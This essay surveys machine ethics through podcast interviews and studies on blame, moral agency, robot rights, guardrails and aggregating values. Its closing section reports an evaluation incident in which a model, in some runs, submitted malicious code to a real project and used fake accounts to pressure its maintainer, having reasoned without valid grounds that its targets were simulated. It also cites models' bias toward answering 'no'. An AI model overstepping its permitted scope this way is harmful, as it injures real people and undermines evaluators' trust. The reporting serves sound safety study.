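Olivia Gambelin, who runs an ethics consultancy, wrote her master's thesis at Edinburgh on automated cars. In *Probability & moral responsibility with Olivia Gambelin* (Byford and Gambelin, 2020), she discussed a moral responsibility gap (misprinted in the transcript as "more responsibility gap"). When an automated car kills someone, people feel that they must blame somebody, but it is not clear whom. This is close to Matthias's gap but weaker, since it may be unclear who is to blame even when someone is.

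People with a technical background kept telling Gambelin that the problem would solve itself, because if engineers made cars so good that only freak accidents remained, there would be hardly any deaths to assign blame for. She called this the probability intuition, and argued that the blame for each crash would rise as crashes became rarer. People blame a first offender with every advantage more than someone from a broken home with a long criminal record, because they think the first offender should have known better. They would likewise forgive an experimental car more readily than one that is supposed to be nearly perfect.

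Both claims can be true. The intuition is right about total blame, and Gambelin may be right about the blame for each crash, which is what matters to the victim's family. If crashes fell from 100 to 10 and people assigned twice as much blame for each, total blame would still fall by 80%.

Her argument is more convincing as a prediction about public anger than as an account of who deserves blame. The first offender in her comparison is more to blame because they had more control over their choice. But a safer car may mean that its manufacturer took more care, which is a reason to blame the manufacturer less. She told Byford that she had only begun to explore the subject.

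Malle told Byford that owners who can change the moral settings of their cars share responsibility with the manufacturer and with whoever made the rules. Responsibility is clearer, he said, if a city or taxi company runs the cars with the same settings for everyone, because people then know whom to hold responsible and who must fix the problem. This would not satisfy Matthias, because a taxi company can't predict a learning car's behaviour any better than its manufacturer can. But a company can accept responsibility in advance, and a city can make that a condition of the company's licence.

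### Malle's experiment on blame

For several years, Malle had been running experiments on how people assign blame, though he did not discuss them with Byford. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz tested whether this also held in Japan.

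In the second experiment, Japanese students and American online workers read about a runaway train carrying four miners. Each participant read that either a repairman or an advanced repair robot could stop the train by opening a chute and dropping a load of coal onto the track, but another miner would fall through and die. Participants said whether opening the chute was morally permissible, then learned what the repairman or robot had done and marked on a slider how much blame he or it deserved. The analysis covered 1,134 people.

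| Average blame | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chute | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Did not open it | 14.3 | 23.7 |

People blamed the robot and the human about equally for opening the chute, but blamed the robot more for doing nothing. The difference between these patterns was small but statistically significant (p = 0.02). Both agents still received more blame for acting than for doing nothing, so the results do not show that people want robots to sacrifice someone whenever that would save more people. American participants were about as likely to permit the sacrifice by the robot (54.8%) as by the human (56.8%). Japanese participants permitted it more often for the robot (50.6%) than for the human (39.7%).

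Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a person would hesitate to kill, and so excuse the hesitation, but cannot do the same for a robot. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. The extra blame for the robot's inaction was not statistically significant among the Americans alone, perhaps because there were fewer of them.

The averages in the table cover only people who were willing to blame a robot. Before comparing blame, the researchers excluded about 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese who read about the robot, because these participants said that it was not a proper target of moral judgment or blamed its designers instead. Their answers were closer to Bryson's view that responsibility lies with the people who make and use the robot.

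Other studies have found different patterns. In *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), people blamed humans and machines equally for violating norms, but the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company could benefit from presenting its car as an independent decision-maker. Findings on traffic accidents are also mixed. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe crash, and another in which they judged the automated crash more harshly.

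Evidence about whom people blame cannot show that a robot deserves blame, but it does give manufacturers a reason to expect that customers will sometimes blame a robot for caution they would forgive in a nurse.

### Danaher's behavioural test

Whether a robot can be blamed is a question about moral agency. John Danaher, a legal academic at Galway, was more interested in moral patiency and how anyone could tell that a robot had it. In the Machine Ethics Podcast's *Automation and Utopia with John Danaher*, released in January 2020, he defined moral standing as a limit on how others may treat something, whatever they want. For example, he could smash his laptop if he liked, but he could not do the same to his dog.

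Danaher called his position ethical behaviourism and compared it to the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. On most theories, moral standing depends on having a mind of some sort, such as being conscious or having desires, and Danaher accepted that this was plausible. But people can't observe each other's minds directly, so they judge them by behaviour. Danaher concluded that they should judge robots the same way. If a robot consistently behaves like a being that people already grant moral standing, they should grant it the same standing, even if they know engineers built it. He did not say whether any existing robot met this test.

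The main objection is that a machine's inner workings matter more than its behaviour. Danaher replied that scientists know which brain activity goes with which experience only because they asked people what they felt or watched how they behaved. He also imagined a creature that walked and talked like a human but turned out to have no brain. He would conclude that moral standing does not require a brain, rather than that the creature lacked moral standing. Byford thought most people would find it easier to believe that the creature was not conscious.

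Danaher is right that the evidence begins with behaviour, but behaviour is good evidence of a mind only when a mind best explains it. A dog yelps when someone treads on its paw, and no one designed it to yelp to win sympathy, whereas a toy may yelp because its makers wanted people to grow fond of it. Danaher's test requires far more than a yelp, but a company could imitate more behaviour too, and the fourth UK principle exists because companies have a reason to do so. Engineers can also inspect a robot's software in a way that nobody can inspect a friend's mind. Malle had told Byford that a robot deceives people if it says it is sad when nothing inside it corresponds to sadness. On Danaher's view, enough sad behaviour would be a reason to take the sadness seriously.

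### Gunkel's case for robot rights

David Gunkel, a professor of media studies at Northern Illinois University, tried to avoid the question of robot minds. In *Robot Rights with David Gunkel* (Byford and Gunkel, 2020), he said that both sides of the debate wrongly assume that robot rights would be human rights, such as the right to vote. He preferred the analysis of Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century, who divided rights into claims, powers, privileges and immunities. Under this analysis, a robot might have one narrow claim without having any other rights.

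Gunkel's model for robot rights was a river in New Zealand for which Māori campaigners obtained legal personhood. The law protects the river because damage to it would harm the people and animals that depend on it, and nobody had to show that the river itself has feelings. Gunkel thought that even robots with no feelings might need rights for this kind of reason. He also blamed Roman law for leaving modern courts with only two categories, persons and property, so anyone who wants to protect a river has to call it a person.

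Gunkel based this on relational ethics, a view he took partly from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. He said that in practice people respond to others first and classify them afterwards, whereas the usual approach is to decide what something is and then work out how to treat it. His grandfather shot hunting dogs that would not hunt, as if throwing away broken tools, while Gunkel's vet calls him a "pet parent". People's relationship with dogs has changed in that time, even though dogs themselves hardly have. He expected something similar with robots, and pointed to the public sympathy for hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed in the United States. He saw treating things as if they were human as part of social life, and thought people should manage the tendency instead of trying to eliminate it. Some other ethics researchers consider it a mistake that can lead to deception,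 as *Social Robots and Society* notes.

Byford raised the main objection, that two people may relate to the same robot differently and reach opposite conclusions about how to treat it. Gunkel saw this as an opportunity for each to challenge the other, but they would need something to appeal to besides their own relationships. With the dogs, the obvious thing to appeal to is their suffering. If the relationship alone mattered, it would be hard to say what his grandfather got wrong. But dogs could suffer then as well as now, which is why the shooting looks like a mistake and not just the custom of another time.

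The comparison with the river still holds despite this objection, because it depends on effects that people can investigate together. But it is unclear what a right would add to existing law. If a visitor smashes a care home's robot, the home can already sue for the damage. A robot's own claim would matter mainly when the owner wanted to do the damage, for example by wiping the memory of a robot that a resident had talked to every day for six years. But the resident would have the most to lose, and the law could protect her by giving her the claim. Gunkel said that Bryson's side of the debate clings to a humanism that treats everything else as a resource, but in this case a right for the human seems to be enough.

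Later episodes with Mark Coeckelbergh, in November 2022, and Josh Gellers, in March 2023, extended the question to animals and nature. Their topics in the podcast's catalogue include moral standing, the environmental impact of robots and the rights of nature.

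## 2024 to 2026: whether machines can be moral agents or only made safe

Danaher and Gunkel had asked what people might one day owe robots. Once chatbots were in general use, Byford's guests from machine ethics mostly returned to the older question of whether anyone can build a machine with moral judgement, or whether engineers should settle for one that does little harm.

In June 2024, Wallach told Byford that little machine ethics had been done and that computer scientists liked to think of it as value alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour fit human values. Wallach had run workshops where leading AI researchers met philosophers for the first time, and he found the computer scientists cavalier about ethics. Many of them talked as if superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every kind of thinking, would be safe once its values matched human ones. But human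 values conflict, even within one person, and deciding which should take priority is an ethical question. Under Wallach's own proposal, "trade-off ethics", making an ethical choice requires considering the downsides of each option as well as its benefits.

Wallach worried less about superintelligence than about people overestimating machines' intelligence and letting them make critical decisions. AI has become far more capable since 2024, so his worry now applies more to machines' judgement than to their ability. A system can be very good at finding flaws in software and still judge poorly whose software it may attack.

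### Bridge: designing character in

Byford and Bridge recorded their conversation in September 2025, just after a conference on superintelligence at Exeter. Bridge said that alignment appeared when people began to panic about what powerful systems might do. He added that it had excited industry more than universities, though this was only his impression. He is interested in machine ethics himself, and objects to adding morality to a system afterwards. He thinks engineers favour rewarding a machine for good consequences, or training it on examples of people following rules, because these methods are easy to turn into software. A rule general enough to cover every situation is too vague to apply to any of them.

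Bridge prefers virtue ethics, which starts from what it is to be a good person. On this view, a compassionate person does not have to calculate whether to help. Bridge takes three ideas from Aristotle: *telos*, the end that something serves; *ergon*, its function in reaching that end (the transcript has "argon"); and *arete*, the excellence it needs to perform the function well. His example was the algorithm that chooses what people see on social media. He said it goes wrong because its designers treat it as part of a company and leave out the user. The table applies the three ideas to the algorithm, first as part of a company and then with the user included.

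| | Company only | Company and user |
|---|---|---|
| End | Profit | Profit and the user's well-being |
| Function | Choose posts that keep her scrolling | Choose posts that are worth her time |
| Excellence | Predicting what will hold her attention | Noticing that she is low and changing what she sees |

If an anxious teenager lingers over posts about despair, the first algorithm will show her more of them. Bridge thought current models could recognise that she was unhappy, so a well-designed one would not need a special rule for her. He also linked social media to a steep rise in suicide among girls. He gave no source, and the timing alone could not show that social media caused the rise.

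The scheme explains what is wrong with the first algorithm, but not whether profit or the girl's well-being should take priority when they conflict. Bridge's broader theory is that people call something good when it serves the larger system it belongs to, as a sharp knife serves someone cutting a tomato. Gunkel's grandfather could have used that standard to defend shooting dogs that would not hunt.

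Bridge also had no method for building such a machine. Teachers foster compassion through a child's emotions and habits, and he acknowledged that machines lack emotions of that kind and that he could not directly apply to them what he knew about children. He looked to animals for clues about where moral behaviour comes from. From memory, he cited a 2018 comparison of fifteen primate species in which vervet monkeys shared more readily than chimpanzees. Some of these details are wrong. He almost certainly meant a 2014 study by Judith Burkart and colleagues (the transcript has "Porekart"), and the generous monkeys were probably marmosets or tamarins. But he was right about his main point, that the best predictor of unprompted giving was how much animals other than the mother helped to raise the young. This may help to explain compassion in primates, but it is hard to see how an engineer could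 use it.

### Semler: moral agency without feeling

Bridge thinks emotion drives moral behaviour, so a machine that feels nothing is a puzzle for him. Semler, who has since moved from Cornell Tech to Birkbeck in London, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, thinks a moral agent need not feel anything. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, has the strong reading in mind and defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action". By consciousness she means experience from the inside, such as the way pain hurts. She argues that an agent could have each of these four capacities without it:

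1. **Action.** The agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. People hold most of their beliefs without feeling anything, and drivers brake without being aware of every press of the pedal.
2. **Moral concepts.** The agent can use ideas such as wrongness and pain. Toddlers can act but do not yet have these concepts. Someone who had never felt pain could still know that others want to avoid it and that causing it is bad.
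3. **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** The agent notices what matters morally, counts it for or against an option, and would decide differently if the reasons were different. If the short way home would injure a bystander, it takes the long way.
4. **Moral understanding.** The agent can explain why something is wrong and apply the explanation to a new case.

Semler supports the argument with a well-known thought experiment about a philosophical zombie, a creature that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. It screams and pulls its hand off a hot stove without feeling pain. Semler counts the zombie as a moral agent because it uses moral concepts and weighs reasons as people do.

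Carissa Véliz, another of Byford's guests, has argued that algorithms cannot be moral agents because an agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that people sometimes make moral decisions without such a feeling, or against it, and that feelings can mislead. This is a good answer to the claim that every moral decision needs a feeling behind it. It is less convincing against the view that someone who had never felt anything could not have come to care about moral reasons, since the people in her examples have all felt pain and guilt at some time. The zombie thought experiment cannot settle the matter because the zombie has every human ability by definition. The experiment also doesn't help engineers build such a zombie, and Semler thinks no existing system is close to being a moral agent.

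The third capacity is the easiest to test, because an agent that responds to reasons should not reverse its decision when only the wording changes. In a 2025 paper, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared how language models and Americans respond to moral dilemmas. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was phrased, so they could advise against doing something and also against not doing it. The human participants did not show this bias. The bias probably came from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. AI companies have since replaced those models with newer ones, which may do better.

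### Deploy anyway, or scale back

Towards the end of their interview, Byford and Semler discussed what companies should do in the meantime. Companies want AI that can work without someone checking everything it does. But most decisions have a moral side that nobody can neatly separate from the technical side, and nobody knows how to build a machine that handles the moral side well. Companies can either deploy the systems anyway and accept the harm, or restrict them to work that needs no moral judgement and accept that they will be much less useful.

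Byford's example was COMPAS ("compass" in the transcript), a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Even if it had no bias and its estimates were excellent, Semler would still want a human to decide on bail, because people want the decision made by someone who is responsible for it and recognises the defendant as a person.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, extends the argument to machines that really are moral agents. If they were not conscious, they would have no feelings and, in her view, would not be moral patients. She thinks these differences from humans matter when a decision involves a relationship or certain kinds of responsibility, so success in machine ethics would not justify handing every moral decision to a machine. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, disputes part of this, arguing that autonomy can give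 a being moral standing even if nothing can go well or badly for it. If so, engineers trying to build a better decision-maker might also create something that people have duties towards.

Semler also told Byford that language models cannot be fully safe unless they can truly reason morally. That seems too strong as a general rule. A dishwasher is quite safe without being a moral agent, and human judges, who are moral agents, sometimes jail the wrong person. Byford and Slavkovik (2019) discussed a narrower aim in *Moral reasoning with Marija Slavkovik*. Slavkovik wanted a robot to fetch a clean cup without pulling it out of somebody's hands, and she did not mind whether philosophers called that agency.

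### Raper: from moral machines to safe ones

When Rebecca Raper was first interviewed, in 2020, she was a doctoral candidate at Oxford Brookes with a project called "Autonomous Moral Artificial Intelligence", according to the Machine Ethics Podcast. Byford and Raper (2026) returned to the subject in *Safe and Moral AI with Rebecca Raper*, after she had become a robotics lecturer at Cranfield. By then she had come to think that researchers should worry less about replicating human morality and more about making systems safe. She said that aligning a machine with human values risks favouring one group's values over another's.

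Raper also criticized guardrails. After a language model has learned from an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training, its makers train it further and restrict what it may produce. She compared this to policing: a more powerful system needs more police, and some bad outputs will always get past them. The restrictions also get in the way of legitimate work. Byford gave the example of a researcher or journalist who wants a blunt answer about a taboo subject.

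Raper instead wants people to govern how a system makes decisions from pre-training onwards, and to check it again before release. She calls the result moral assurance. She admitted that the mechanism still needs work, and offered film age ratings as a simple model.

Byford replied that a website recommending films to children can rule out unsuitable ones because its makers know who its users are. He asked how the makers of a general chatbot could know the context in advance, when it may get any question from anyone. Raper answered that her framework would shape the decisions of any AI system instead of blocking particular outputs, but she did not explain where the context would come from. Her comparison with films also weakens her argument, because a board rates a film after it is made and the cinema checks the customer's age at the door. This process is more like a guardrail than pre-training.

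Robotics makes early governance harder still. Raper sees many engineers put a packaged AI system straight into a machine, often without knowing the risks. She imagined a robot that is trained to put red boxes in the bin and throws away a treasured toy because it looks like one. An engineer who bought the model had no say in its pre-training and can only test the robot, restrict it and keep it away from toys. For most of the people Raper wants to reach, assurance would have to come after training.

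Some experimental evidence supports acting early. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the data before training language models from scratch. Compared with models given safeguards after training, these models were more than ten times better at resisting later attempts to teach them the material, but they could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that filtering also worked on AI models of proteins, but that the protection did not necessarily survive further training.

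These results only partly support Raper. Filtering works when someone can list the subjects a model should never learn, but nobody can write such a list for fairness, or for when a care robot should call a resident's daughter. Filtering would also leave Byford's researcher worse off, because the model would not have the knowledge at all.

### Whose values

Raper also has to choose values, because a safety check needs a standard, and even an age rating depends on someone's view of what children should see. Slavkovik studies how to reach a standard when people disagree. In her example, a robot reminds someone to take medicine. Some people would want the robot to tell their children if they refused, and others would hate that.

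She distrusts majority voting for such questions. A vegetarian does not have to start eating meat because everyone else at the table does. Majority votes can also contradict each other, as in a legal example she described to Byford. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which legally requires that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it. They might answer as follows.

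| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge follows the law, but the majority answers, taken together, break it. *Judgement aggregation* is the study of how to combine such answers without contradiction. One method accepts the answer with the most support, then adds the next most popular answer that is consistent with those already accepted. That works well if 99 out of 100 judges agree that there was a contract. Here every majority is two to one, so the result depends on which questions the court settles first. If it starts with the two facts, it must find the defendant liable, but if it starts with the contract and the verdict, it must conclude that there was no breach.

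Another method is to choose the consistent set of answers that differs least from what the judges said. This also ends in a tie, because each judge's answers differ from the other two's in four places in total. Whoever decides how to break the tie therefore decides the case.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that alignment researchers who train models on people's preferences face the same problem, because they still have to choose whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them. In the paper's example, a program decides whether to remove a post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child in the Vietnam War. Leaving it up has two points in its favour, its historical importance and its place in the public domain, and one against, the child's exposure. Removing it protects children but hides history.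 If an option needs two points in its favour, leaving the photograph up is the only permitted choice. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither choice is permitted. Asking more people about the photograph would not settle which rule the program should use.

### A model's answers and its conduct

Even with an agreed standard, asking a model moral questions is a poor way to find out whether the model will meet that standard. In July 2026, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, on a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off.

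Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

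In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then re-created the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation. A sincere belief that nobody was real would partly excuse its actions, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that its stated reasons for the conclusion were invalid. In Semler's terms, the model could identify a moral reason but often did not act on it. Bridge had similarly said that people can know the right thing to do and still not do it unless something motivates them.

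The test shows that good answers to moral questions are weak evidence of good conduct, though it cannot show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, with their safeguards on. Conduct is also hard to test, because a model may behave differently in real work than when it treats its situation as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad conduct seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good conduct deserves less trust when the model has recognised the test, so anyone offering moral assurance would need tests that a model cannot distinguish from real work.
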